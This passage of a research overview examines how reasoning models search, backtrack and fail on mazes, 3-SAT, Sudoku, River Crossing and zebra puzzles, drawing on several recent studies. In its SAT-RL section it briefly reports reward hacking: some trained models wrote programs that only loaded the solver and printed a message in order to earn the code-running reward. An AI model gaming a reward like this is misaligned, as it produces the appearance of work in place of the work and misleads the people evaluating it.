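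Training on shortest paths also makes each wrong turn during a retreat set the walker back further. A walker that turns round by accident is now facing forward, so it goes to the leaf and has to start its retreat again. To leave a branch with three diamonds, it needs six successes in a row, three with probability 5/6 and three with probability 1/6, which takes about 373 attempts on average.

### What the reward adds

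In the reinforcement learning version, the model generates its own walks. A walk $y$ with target $x$ earns

$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ reaches } x\} - \beta |y|$$

where $|y|$ is the number of steps and $\beta$ is the penalty per step. The penalty is essential. Given unlimited time, a random walker in a finite maze always reaches the target eventually, so the first term is the same for every walk and only the length separates good walks from bad ones. Wei and Kim expect that a limit on the number of steps would work as well.

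Many of these walks enter wrong branches, so they include the retreats that the shortest paths lack. If $\Theta_{s,a}$ is the table's score for taking edge $a$ in situation $s$, and $J$ is the expected reward, then with a penalty of 1 per step

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \Theta_{s,a}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[d_x(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\left(\bar h_x(s) - h_x(a)\right)\right]$$

Here $d_x(s)$ is the expected number of visits to the situation, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the current probability of the edge, $h_x(a)$ is the expected number of steps remaining after taking it, and $\bar h_x(s)$ is the average of $h_x(a)$ over the available edges. An edge becomes more likely if it leads to the target sooner than average. The walker can therefore learn to retreat without being shown a correct retreat, as long as it sometimes retreats by chance and reaches the target sooner when it does.

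Retreating improves first near the leaves. A walker facing the fork there has probably just come from a wrong leaf, so the reward favours continuing towards the fork from the start. In the middle of a branch, the reward can initially discourage this, because a walker facing the fork may be returning from a failure or may have turned round by accident on the correct branch, in which case it should turn back. As forward movement becomes reliable, these accidental turns disappear, leaving only walkers that are returning from a failure. Wei and Kim prove that the probabilities of continuing forward and of continuing back both then approach 1.

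The trained walker needs a time of order $WK$ to find the target, while the walker trained on shortest paths needs a time of order $W L^K$. For $W = 3$, $K = 3$ and $L = 5$, with constants left out, that is 9 against 375. The recurrence in Wei and Kim's proof also allows an exact calculation:

| | Trained with reward | Trained on shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| Order of growth, without constants | 9 | 375 |
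| Average steps from a wrong leaf back to the fork | 7 | about 1,580 |
| Average steps to reach the target | 36 | about 3,200 |

The formula underestimates the gap because each additional diamond multiplies the work of a retreat by roughly $(L+1)^2/L$, which is 7.2 here, rather than by 5.

In a simulation with $W = K = 15$ and $L = 5$, the reward-trained walker's expected time converged to 900 steps, or $4WK$, as expected for a walker that retreats perfectly but chooses branches at random. Such a walker enters 14 wrong branches on average, spends 62 steps in each, and needs 32 steps for the direct route. By the same recurrence, a walker trained on shortest paths would need more than a trillion steps. Wei and Kim got similar results for reward training when they used PPO on sampled walks, a one-layer transformer, or branches of unequal length.

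### Dead ends in the training data

Imitation can also teach a model to retreat. Wei and Kim prove that the pretrained model also reaches the target in a time of order $WK$ if it imitates the reward-trained model's walks, a process known as distillation. Learning to retreat therefore depends mainly on whether the training data includes dead ends and the way out of them. An advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model produces this data itself. This agrees with Qin and colleagues' Countdown model, which learned to search by imitation before GRPO improved it.

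*Search, Fail, Recover* reports an experiment close to this setting. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had to find a path through a hidden graph, seeing only the moves available from its current position. Training on failed branches as well as correct paths raised its success rate by 72.7 percentage points over training on correct paths alone. On 4×4 Sudoku boards, the gain was 17 to 18 points. The Sudoku model was larger, so the two gains are only roughly comparable, but both are in the direction the theorem predicts.

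Much of the exponential time comes from the walker's lack of memory. Wei and Kim also consider an outside program that stops the walker from using an edge twice in the same direction. With this program, the walker trained on shortest paths takes time of order $WKL$, or 45 in the small example. A language model can look back at its own trace, so it may already have some of this memory. The exponential gap is therefore a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning improves real models, but the explanation of where the training signal comes from does not depend on that gap.

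### What the maze leaves out

A failure in the maze is unmistakable, because the walker reaches a leaf that is not the target and can only turn back. It is also obvious that the walker should always retreat to the fork, since no choice inside a branch could have gone better.

Neither is true of a problem with coupled constraints. In the three-meeting example, a solver has to recognise that "A at 9" can't lead to a solution, or at least work out that A, not B, is the cause when C fails. Always returning to the first choice would work in that example, but it would be very wasteful in a Sudoku.

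The walker also keeps no record of failed branches. At the fork, it picks any branch with equal probability, including the one it has just left. Wei and Kim keep this choice fixed to simplify the proof, and note that if they trained it, the walker would learn to avoid the last branch but none of the earlier ones. If the walker kept a record of every failed branch, it would enter an average of seven wrong branches in the large simulation, half as many as it does without one.

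*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof for the case with memory. Its transformer receives the full history of its moves through a hidden tree and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Training on trees one level deep, then two, produces a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees. One part of the network tracks the moves already tried, and another triggers a move back up after a failed leaf. But the environment ends the attempt if the model repeats a move, and it labels each failed leaf as a failure, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself that a branch is hopeless.

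### Judging the state or the story behind it

A full search history can also interfere with the decision to turn back. Whether a partial assignment is a dead end depends on the choices it contains and the values still open, not on how the solver reached it. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transformers learn to ignore the path taken.

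The task was 3-SAT, in which a solver must set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a formula holds. Each clause lists three settings and holds if at least one is met. The transformers had about six million parameters and learned from 5,000 traces of a conventional solver working on 50-variable formulas. A separate program propagated constraints, exposed any contradictions and wrote out the current state, including the alternatives already tried, so the transformer only had to choose the next assignment or backtrack.

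Phua and colleagues then collected 28,420 pairs of situations with identical states but different histories. An ordinary transformer made the same decision in both situations for only 71.4% of the pairs. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a solver can often choose among several good variables. But without its history, the model also became worse at distinguishing when to continue from when to backtrack. Its score fell from 0.94 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

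A modified transformer with no access to earlier decisions gave matching answers in every pair, as its design guarantees. When Phua and colleagues removed the history at test time, the modified transformer solved 93.4% of the formulas and the ordinary one solved 4.8%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary model because its training had always included a history. With the history left in, the modified model solved 28.9% and the ordinary one 16.5%. The modified model did worse with the history than without it because the position numbers went beyond the range used in its training.

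An ordinary transformer trained on 100,000 separate states, without histories, solved 93.0%, so the ordinary design alone does not cause the problem. Training on running traces seems to make the model rely on the route. A reasoning model also works from a growing trace, and Phua and colleagues suggest that it may have the same problem, but they did not test one. Simply deleting the history would not solve it, because in a long trace the current state is often scattered over many earlier passages. The model would first have to write down the current state, including what it has already ruled out.

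### Seeing a dead end before the contradiction

All of this concerns contradictions that propagation has already exposed. "A at 9" is a harder case because no contradiction has appeared yet. Phua and colleagues gave a search a perfect detector for such states, which raised the success rate from 50.8% to 100% and cut the average number of backtracks per solved formula from 518 to 1.9. They also trained two detectors on correct labels, but neither helped. Depending on the threshold, the detectors either never intervened or cut off branches that contained solutions.

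Rejecting a good state does more harm than missing a dead end. If the detector misses a dead end, the search wastes time but finds the contradiction later, whereas after a wrong rejection it may never return to the only branch that works. When a search path contains $M$ checks and each wrongly rejects a good state with probability $\alpha$, the path survives with probability $(1 - \alpha)^M$, which is about 12% for 20 checks at a 10% error rate. Phua and colleagues confirmed the asymmetry by adding errors to the perfect detector. With 10% false rejections, the search still solved 88.6% of the formulas, because many had more than one route to a solution, but with 30% it solved only 17.4%. Missing half of all dead ends did not reduce the success rate.

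Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested released models on the same question in *FINEREASON*. They took 500 partial states from each of four puzzles (Sudoku, graph colouring, logic grids and the arithmetic game 24) and asked the models whether each state could still lead to a solution. Half of the Sudoku boards were solvable. The table gives the Sudoku results in per cent. The share of solvable boards that each model wrongly rejected is calculated from the published figures, and the last column comes from a separate test of the next move.

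| Model | Correct judgements | Dead ends detected | Solvable boards rejected | Correct next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 73.2 | 11 | 70.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 69.2 | 87.2 | 48 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 6.4 | 2 | 38.8 |

GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, declared almost every board solvable, while the two reasoning models detected most of the dead ends. But Google's Gemini model also rejected nearly half of the good boards, so it would often have abandoned a correct partial solution. o1 rejected only 11% of them, but even that rate would add up in a long search. If o1 made 20 independent checks along the only path to a solution and never reconsidered a rejection, the path would pass all 20 about 9% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and a model can return to a branch it has rejected, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly such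 errors accumulate.

Sudoku was the hardest of the four puzzles for o1, which judged 97.4% of states correctly in the game of 24 and 94.6% in graph colouring. Chen and colleagues say dead ends are harder to spot in Sudoku because its search tree is deeper. These scores are for the first reasoning models, which date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

### How far to go back

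Chen and colleagues tested whether models could choose the next move when told which states were solvable. The model had to make one valid move to another solvable state or, if it was at a dead end, undo exactly one move. Most models did much worse at the dead ends, and their most common error was failing to return to the previous state.

In this test, the models did not reliably carry out chronological backtracking on request. The result is weaker evidence about whether they could find their way out of a dead end by their own method, because the scoring is strict. Some models went back two or more moves, which is what backjumping does when the mistake lies further back. The reasoning models also often undid a move and tried another value in the same turn. The instructions allowed only one change, so these answers were wrong, but they could be sensible in an actual search.

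*Search, Fail, Recover* defines the best place to return to as the latest point from which a solution is still possible. This point usually lies between the beginning and the previous choice. Not going back far enough leaves the solver in a branch with no solution, and going back too far discards correct work. Identifying the point takes the same judgement that the detectors in Phua and colleagues' study failed to learn.

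Going back one step can be worse than starting over. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) compares several rules for what to do after a conflict on very hard Sudoku boards. The worst rule restored the board to its state before the latest guess without ruling out the digit that had just failed. This lowered the score by 19.6 points with one model and 26.8 with another, since the solver could make the same guess again. Returning to a randomly chosen earlier guess worked better.

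Conventional solvers avoid both problems by backjumping and recording the combination of decisions that failed. *CORE* (2026) adapts this method to language models. The model proposes decisions, an outside verifier identifies which of them conflict, and a search program jumps back past the others, so the model never has to work out which decision caused the failure.

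## Random 3-SAT and river crossing: accuracy as problems get harder

Researchers who test released models cannot control the training and often see little more than the answers. They usually make a problem harder in steps and record how accuracy falls. Two of the most discussed accuracy curves come from random 3-SAT formulas and a river-crossing puzzle. Both show reasoning models failing as the problems get harder, but they provide much less information about how the models search.

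### Where random formulas are hardest

Phua and colleagues' transformers worked on 3-SAT formulas, in which each clause needs at least one of its three settings to hold. Here is a small example with three clauses:

1. *a* is true, or *b* is true, or *c* is true.
2. *a* is false, or *b* is true, or *c* is false.
3. *a* is false, or *b* is false, or *c* is true.

Setting *a* to true satisfies the first clause, but the other two then hold only if *b* and *c* have the same value. Each clause rules out one of the eight possible assignments, which leaves five solutions.

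The ratio of clauses to variables, here 3/3 = 1, largely determines how hard a random formula is. Each random clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has $2^n (7/8)^m$ solutions on average. For ten variables, the average is 269 solutions at a ratio of 1, about three at 4.3 and 0.02 at 8.

As the number of clauses per variable increases, large random 3-SAT formulas change abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. A method from statistical physics gives a threshold of about 4.267 clauses per variable, and *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) proves that random formulas at a ratio of 4.268 are almost always unsatisfiable. It is still unknown whether the threshold converges to a constant as the formulas grow.

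Well below the threshold, a formula has so many solutions that most early choices can still lead to one. Well above it, contradictions appear after a few choices, so a solver can quickly prove that there is no solution. Near the threshold, solutions are scarce and a wrong choice may not cause a contradiction until much later. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) ran a conventional solver on formulas with 75 variables and found that the median number of guesses peaked at a ratio of about 4.26.

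This pattern describes typical random formulas, not the worst case. Worst-case hardness should no longer be stated in terms of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and OpenAI both refuted it in October 2026. Small formulas are no easier as a result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

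### DeepSeek-R1 near the threshold

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested language models on both sides of the threshold. They generated 300 random formulas for each combination of size (3 to 10 variables) and ratio (1 to 11 clauses per variable), and used about 5,000 of them in the experiments. Some prompts gave the formula as lists of numbers. Others turned it into a menu puzzle, in which each clause is a diner who is satisfied if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The model had to find a solution or report that none existed.

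GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did best at low and high ratios, and their accuracy fell to about 10% in between. R1 also did worse in this hard region, but it was still more accurate there than the other models were in the easy regions.

High accuracy on formulas with many clauses per variable is weak evidence that a model can solve them. At 8 clauses per variable, at least 97% of random ten-variable formulas have no solution, so a model can score well by calling every long formula unsatisfiable. Hazra and colleagues found almost exactly this kind of answer, with the formula's complexity given as the reason.

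A second curve, which plots accuracy on satisfiable formulas against the number of solutions, is more informative. The other models did better when there were many solutions, as one would expect from guessing or greedy choice. R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. This is good evidence that R1 was not relying on luck, but it doesn't show that R1 backtracked. Ten variables have only 1,024 assignments, so a solver could also find a rare solution by repairing a failed assignment or by trying assignments in order.

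R1 usually classified satisfiable formulas correctly when asked only whether a solution existed, though it often failed to find one when asked to. Hazra and colleagues attribute this to incomplete search. But a search normally shows that a formula is satisfiable by finding a solution, so some of R1's correct answers may have come from cues such as a small number of clauses.

### What the search traces contain

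Hazra and colleagues also labelled passages in the traces and compared them with known search algorithms. In one trace, R1 backtracks in the strict sense. It sets variable 6 to true and finds that one clause now requires variable 1 to be true while another requires it to be false. It identifies variable 6 as the cause and changes it to false, keeping its earlier choices. When this fails too, it goes back further and changes variable 5, and later variable 10. R1 also looks for forced values and considers which variables occur most often, as conventional solvers do. Given the same formula, GPT-4o goes through the clauses in order and never revises a choice.

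R1's search fails anyway. After undoing its choice for variable 3, it continues as if the variable still had a value. It also misses that one clause is already satisfied, leaves part of the tree unexplored, and concludes that the formula may be unsatisfiable, although a solution exists. Mistakes like the one with variable 3 are what one would expect from Phua and colleagues' experiments with search histories.

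The claim that R1 has learned tree search rests on this kind of qualitative labelling. Both of the R1 traces that Hazra and colleagues print are failures. In the second, R1 reports a solution to an unsatisfiable menu puzzle. The traces show that R1 can backtrack, but not how often it does so or how often backtracking leads to the right answer.

R1's search was also less organised on menu puzzles than on lists of numbers, even though the underlying problem was the same. Travel plans and calendars are usually described in words, so R1 may search less well in practice than it does on bare formulas.

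Hazra and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning explains R1's advantage over DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. That may be right, but R1 also learned from worked examples, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of those examples.

### Wandering through a search tree

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models do not search systematically. They set three requirements for a systematic search:

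- **Validity:** every step follows the rules of the problem.
- **Effectiveness:** the search reaches at least one solution.
- **Necessity:** every state it visits helps to reach a solution or to rule out an alternative.

The second requirement makes success part of the definition. By this standard, a perfect backtracking search is unsystematic if it runs out of time or proves that a problem has no solution, while a search that reaches a solution directly through lucky guesses meets all three requirements. The definition therefore can't show that models fail *because* they search unsystematically, since any failure counts as unsystematic.

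Their mathematical argument does not depend on this definition. It concerns a binary tree of depth $d$, in which $m$ of the $2^d$ leaves are solutions. At each decision, the solver forgets one of the branches with probability $p$, and never returns to it. If $q = 1 - p$, the probability of keeping the whole path to a given solution is $q^{d-1}$, so the probability of losing it is $1 - q^{d-1}$. The solver fails only if it loses all $m$ solutions, which gives a success rate of

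$$p_s = 1 - \left(1 - q^{d-1}\right)^m$$

The success rate falls exponentially with depth when a problem has one solution, but when it has several, the rate stays close to 100% at shallow depths and then drops. Lu and colleagues warn that a benchmark of small problems might cover only the depths before the drop and make a model look reliable.

The formula is a simplification. It assumes that forgetting a branch at any point on the way to a solution prevents the solver from reaching that solution, although a solver that forgot branches at random would often forget a useless one. It also treats solutions as independent, although those in the same part of the tree would disappear together. Correcting these assumptions would change the numbers, but success would still fall with depth.

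### Why a falling curve does not identify the procedure

The formula also assumes that the solver can take more than $d \cdot 2^d$ steps, which is about 21 million at depth 20. No model writes a trace that long. Suppose a solver backtracks perfectly but has time to check only 1,000 leaves, and the single solution is equally likely to be at any leaf in the tree. The solver always succeeds if the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and otherwise succeeds with probability $1{,}000/2^d$. The table compares this solver with one that has unlimited time but forgets a branch 5% of the time.

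| Depth | Forgetful solver, 1 solution | Forgetful solver, 10 solutions | Perfect backtracking, 1 solution, 1,000 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 63% | 100% | 98% |
| 15 | 49% | 100% | 3% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 14% | 77% | 0% |

The perfect backtracker has the steepest fall in accuracy of the three. Its curve is flat and then collapses, but Lu and colleagues expect the same pattern from a wandering solver when there are several solutions. We therefore can't tell a perfect backtracker from a wandering solver by the shape of an accuracy curve. The same limit applies to ZebraLogic's falling accuracy on logic puzzles and to the fall in feasible itineraries as travellers add constraints.

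Lu and colleagues also asked six models, including R1 and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items with repeats. The models found a smaller share of the orderings as the full list grew. This result has the same ambiguity, because a longer list also takes more tokens to write.

Their traces are better evidence of wandering. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. It repeatedly tries 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it finds 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). On the same numbers, QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, alternates between two failed ideas about 90 times until it runs out of tokens. A search that kept track of its failures would not repeat them like this, however few tokens it had. Claude's answer was correct, so its accuracy score would not have revealed the repetition.

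### The River Crossing dispute

The best-known dispute about such curves began in June 2025, when Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero on four puzzles once the puzzles became complex enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and o3-mini, with 25 samples for each puzzle size.

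In River Crossing, one of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. This rule applies on both banks and in the boat, so each crossing limits who can travel next. The boat held two people for two or three pairs and three people for larger groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, almost perfectly when it took 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Its first illegal move could come as early as move four.

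Critics soon noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) explains that a boat for four can carry any number of pairs across, but a boat for $k$ people, where $k$ is two or three, can carry at most $2k - 1$ pairs across. The original tests included puzzles with a boat for three and more than five pairs, on which even a perfect solver would have had an accuracy of zero.

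In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They replied that their main finding still held, because most failures began at three pairs, which is solvable.

The search space for three pairs is small. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible states for $n$ pairs as $2^{2n+1}$, including many that break the rules. That is 128 states for three pairs, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens could use 500 on each. The token limit therefore doesn't explain these failures, and a complete search without mistakes would have succeeded.

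Trace length supports the same conclusion. Across the puzzles, the models wrote more as the problems got harder, but began to write less near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most models were well below their token limit. If a backtracking search had failed because it ran out of tokens, it would have reached that limit.

But the failures may have come from checking the rules rather than from searching. In a printed trace for two pairs, Claude sends both actors across first. This is allowed because both agents stay behind, but Claude then decides that it has caused a problem. Rejecting good states can make even a perfect search fail, as in Phua and colleagues' experiments. Researchers would have to examine the moves one by one to tell checking errors from search errors.

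### Larger crossings can be easier

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and running each one ten times. The model had little difficulty when the boat held two people, which makes the puzzle solvable for at most three pairs. It also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four and five pairs and a boat for three.

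So the collapse at three pairs was not a general limit of reasoning models, even in 2025. However, Gemini's success with 100 pairs is weak evidence of search, because a simple routine solves the puzzle without reaching a dead end. If two pairs cross together and one pair returns, nobody is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this 98 times and then taking the last two pairs across solves the puzzle in 197 crossings. The solver has to keep repeating the same steps accurately. With a boat for three, this routine makes no progress because only one whole pair fits, so the solver has to split pairs up, and each choice affects the later ones.

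Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare the peak in difficulty to the threshold in random 3-SAT. The comparison is reasonable because five pairs is the most that a three-person boat can get across the river. In both problems, size is a poor measure of how much search the solver needs. A chart ordered only by number of pairs would put an easy puzzle with 100 pairs far to the right of a hard one with five.

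### Handing the search to a solver

A model's accuracy can also hold up on harder problems without the model getting better at search, if another program does the searching. Hazra and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo only to translate menu puzzles into formulas, which they passed to a conventional solver. Accuracy rose across the whole range of ratios, reaching nearly 100% at its best, and the dip near the threshold disappeared.

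In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained models to work this way. They fine-tuned the four- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 on 1,260 problems paired with solver programs, then applied reinforcement learning on SATBench, a set of logic puzzles made from satisfiability formulas. The model could write a program, run it, read the output and revise the program before answering yes or no.

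The reward was the sum of four parts:

| What earned the reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Answer in the required format | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, "I don't know", or wrong answer | 1, 0, or slightly below −1 |
| Program that runs and uses the required solver | 0.1 |
| Formula logically equivalent to the original | 1 |

The penalty for wrong answers makes guessing score slightly worse on average than admitting uncertainty. The last part of the reward differs most from an outcome reward. A solver checks whether any assignment satisfies one formula but not the other, and the model gets the point only if no such assignment exists. The model therefore gets as much reward for stating all the constraints correctly as for giving the right answer.

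The table gives accuracy in per cent on SATBench and on Enigmata, a varied collection of puzzles that Sun and Meel did not use in training.

| Model | SATBench | Enigmata |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 14.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rewarded for answers and working code | 83.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SAT-RL | 97.2 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0 | 70.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0 | 72.5 |

The untrained model's 14.1% understates its ability because fewer than a fifth of its answers were in a readable format. The fairer comparison is with the version that could also run code but was not rewarded for using a solver or stating the constraints correctly. SAT-RL beat it by about 14 points on SATBench and 12 on Enigmata. SATBench scores have also risen without this training, as the two larger models from 2026 show, but we can't tell from a yes-or-no answer how a model reached it.

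When Sun and Meel removed the reward for equivalent formulas, accuracy on SATBench fell only to 91.2%, but the share of correct formulas dropped from 94.0% to 80.6%. Some of the programs only loaded the solver and printed a message, which was enough to earn the reward for running code. Even with the full reward, accuracy on Enigmata fell from 66.6% on easy puzzles to 50.1% on hard ones. The model still has to turn each puzzle into constraints, and a solver can't correct a constraint that the model leaves out or misreads.

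## Zebra and grid puzzles: what the reasoning traces contain

Zebra puzzles make it easier to find out why a model fails. Each has exactly one solution, so a program can check every claim in a trace against that solution. Research from 2026 checked thousands of traces this way and found that the model mostly used deduction, tried a few cases, and was slow to abandon the wrong ones.

### A puzzle with one case split

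In a zebra puzzle, people live in a row of numbered houses, and the clues link their names, drinks, pets and so on. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal live in houses 1, 2 and 3, and that one of them drinks tea, one milk and one water. There are five clues:

1. Ann lives next to Ben.
2. Cal lives next to the tea drinker.
3. Ben drinks tea.
4. Ann drinks milk.
5. Cal does not live in house 1.

Clue 5 puts Cal in house 2 or 3, and no other clue places anyone by itself, so the solver can split the puzzle into cases. If Cal lives in house 2, Ann and Ben must live in houses 1 and 3, which breaks clue 1. The solver then goes back and puts Cal in house 3. Ben has to live in house 2 to be next to Cal, and Ann gets house 1. Cal drinks water, the only drink left.

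A solver who combines clues 1, 2 and 3 does not need to guess. Ann and Cal both live next to Ben, so Ben must be in the middle. The amount of search in a trace therefore depends on the solver's ability to deduce as well as on the puzzle.

### Two measures of difficulty

Lin and colleagues generated each of the 1,000 puzzles in ZebraLogic from its solution. Their program fills in a grid at random, lists the clues that are true of it, and removes clues until removing any more would allow a second solution. A model that overlooks one of the remaining clues therefore can't determine the answer from the rest.

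One of ZebraLogic's measures of difficulty is the size of the search space. A puzzle with $N$ houses and $M$ attributes has $(N!)^M$ possible grids, because the values of each attribute have $N!$ possible orders. The example above has $(3!)^2 = 36$ possible grids, and the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$. This number doesn't depend on the clues, however, and a large grid can be easy if many of its clues directly give a person's house.

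The other measure is the number of conflicts, or contradictions, that the solver Z3 runs into. Luck affects this count. In the example, a solver that first tries Cal in house 3 runs into no conflicts, but a solver that first tries Cal in house 2 runs into one. Lin and colleagues use the average of 32 runs, which evens this out. Z3 also learns from each conflict, so a solver that did not would probably have to backtrack more times than Z3 runs into conflicts.

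In early 2025, most of the models that Lin and colleagues tested struggled once a puzzle had more than about ten million possible grids or 20 conflicts. o1 solved 81.0% of all puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 78.7%, compared with 36.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without long reasoning. By 2026, much smaller models had nearly caught up. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ARBOR* 70.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 75.4% for Qwen3-32B, even though they cut both models off after 8,192 tokens.

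### Turning a trace into a tree

Li and colleagues wanted to know why individual traces fail. Their method, ARBOR, reconstructs the tree of partial assignments that a model explores. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, goes through the trace and labels each step with one of seven operations:

| Operation | What the step does | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | States a new result | Adds a node below the result it depends on |
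| Assume | Tries out a hypothesis | Opens a branch |
| Verify | Checks a result | Records the verdict |
| Prune | Rejects a result or hypothesis | Closes it and everything below it |
| Confirm | Commits to an answer | Marks the answer |
| Restate | Repeats a result | Records the repetition |
| Meta | Adds no content ("let me see") | None |

The labelling model also rewrites the content of each step in a fixed format, so "Cal is in the third house" and "house 3 belongs to Cal" count as the same claim. A conventional program then replays the operations and builds the tree. Each node stores everything the reasoning model had established on that branch.

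The program then applies three tests, which Li and colleagues call oracles. The tests check whether a deduction follows from the stored state and the clues, whether a branch can still lead to a correct solution, and whether a final answer is correct. The second test is easy in a zebra puzzle because the puzzle has only one solution, and a viable branch must agree with it.

This test uses information that the solver does not have. In the example, "Cal in house 2" cannot lead to a solution, but this becomes clear only when Ann and Ben turn out not to be neighbours. If the solver gives up on house 2 for no good reason, ARBOR still counts the switch as justified. If the solver starts with house 3 and leaves that case to rule out house 2, ARBOR records an abandoned branch, even if the solver later comes back. Li and colleagues call this underthinking, which means giving up on a line of reasoning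 that could still succeed. The term is fair when a model loses track of the branch, but ruling out the alternative first is also a sound way to solve the puzzle.

A printed trace shows why the distinction can be hard to draw. Qwen3-8B splits a puzzle into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it leaves the second case, which is still viable, and returns to the first. It repeats an earlier deduction, then makes one that contradicts the first case's assumption, and correctly rejects that case at step 112. The switch at step 86 counts as underthinking, even though it led to this correct rejection.

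### Long chains with few cases

Li and colleagues analysed 2,880 zebra traces from Qwen3-8B, three for each puzzle. The typical trace is one long chain of deductions. The median trace forms a tree 23 levels deep, and the model switches to a different line of reasoning about once every 40 steps. On the arithmetic game of 24, the same model produced trees with a median depth of 7 and switched every seven steps. How the model searches depends heavily on the problem, so results from arithmetic puzzles may be weak evidence of how a model handles tightly linked constraints.

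Of the 877 zebra traces that failed, 783 reached the token limit and 82 gave a wrong answer. Some of the unfinished traces would have succeeded with a higher limit, but the limit alone does not explain why the model solved a puzzle in one attempt and ran out of tokens in another.

Unfinished traces differed from finished ones mainly in how much the model wrote in branches that could not succeed. These dead ends took up 58% of the tokens in unfinished traces and 25% in finished ones, excluding steps that ARBOR had already marked as mistakes. When the model finished a puzzle in one attempt but not in another, the median unfinished trace contained 5,065 dead-end tokens, about twice as many as the finished one. Across the three tasks that Li and colleagues studied, 441 unfinished traces had a finished counterpart, and in all but 20 of them the model had already written at least as much error-free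 text as it needed to finish in the other attempt.

Some of this work is unavoidable, because a solver often has to follow a wrong case for a while before finding the contradiction. The perfect dead-end detector in Phua and colleagues' 3-SAT experiments saved the solver this kind of work.

The model also went back to branches it had already left. It returned at least once to a region with no solution in 85% of unfinished zebra traces, compared with 33% of correct ones. In 48% of all zebra traces, it made deductions inside a case it had already rejected. The rejection was usually correct, and the trace rarely included any mention of reopening the case. In one example, the model worked out that the person who likes cruises cannot live in house 1, then listed house 1 as a possibility again about 40 steps later.

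### Switch words and justified retreats

Some researchers treat words such as "alternatively" as a sign of underthinking and have proposed penalising them during generation. Li and colleagues found that half of the steps containing such words, and 58% of those on zebra puzzles, left a branch that could no longer lead to a solution. A general penalty would discourage these useful switches as well as the harmful ones. It would also miss most of the harmful switches, since the words appeared in only a quarter of the steps that abandoned a viable branch.

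When Li and colleagues identified switches from the tree instead of the wording, 76% of the switches on zebra puzzles left a dead branch. This is well above the share of text the model spends in dead branches, even in unfinished traces. That share is large, so a model that switched at random would also leave dead branches often, but less often than this. The result suggests that the model can detect to some extent when a branch is going badly, which is consistent with *FINEREASON*, where reasoning models had partial success at judging unfinished Sudoku boards.

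### What four mistakes cost

Li and colleagues distinguish eleven kinds of failure. Four of them bear most directly on search:

- **Branch abandonment:** the model leaves a viable case without rejecting it.
- **False rejection:** it rejects a viable case for a false reason.
- **Infeasible derivation:** it derives something that its established results do not allow.
- **Premature finalization:** it commits to an answer that contradicts the puzzle or its own results.

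They measured the effect on correctness with odds ratios, comparing traces of similar length on the same task. If 10% of traces without a mistake end in a wrong answer, an odds ratio of 2.9 means that about 24% of traces with the mistake do. The odds ratios in the table combine zebra puzzles with the game of 24 and a planning task, because so few zebra puzzle traces ended in a wrong answer. The text affected is given as a median share of the trace. For the first two mistakes, this includes everything the model writes before returning to the branch, and for the other two, everything the model builds on the mistake.

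| Mistake | Zebra traces with it | Text affected (zebra) | Odds ratio for a wrong answer (three tasks) | Effect on zebra puzzles alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch abandonment | 44% | 22.8% | 1.07 | Not significant |
| False rejection | 20% | 34.7% | 0.87 | Not significant |
| Infeasible derivation | 60% | 3.1% | 2.90 | Not significant |
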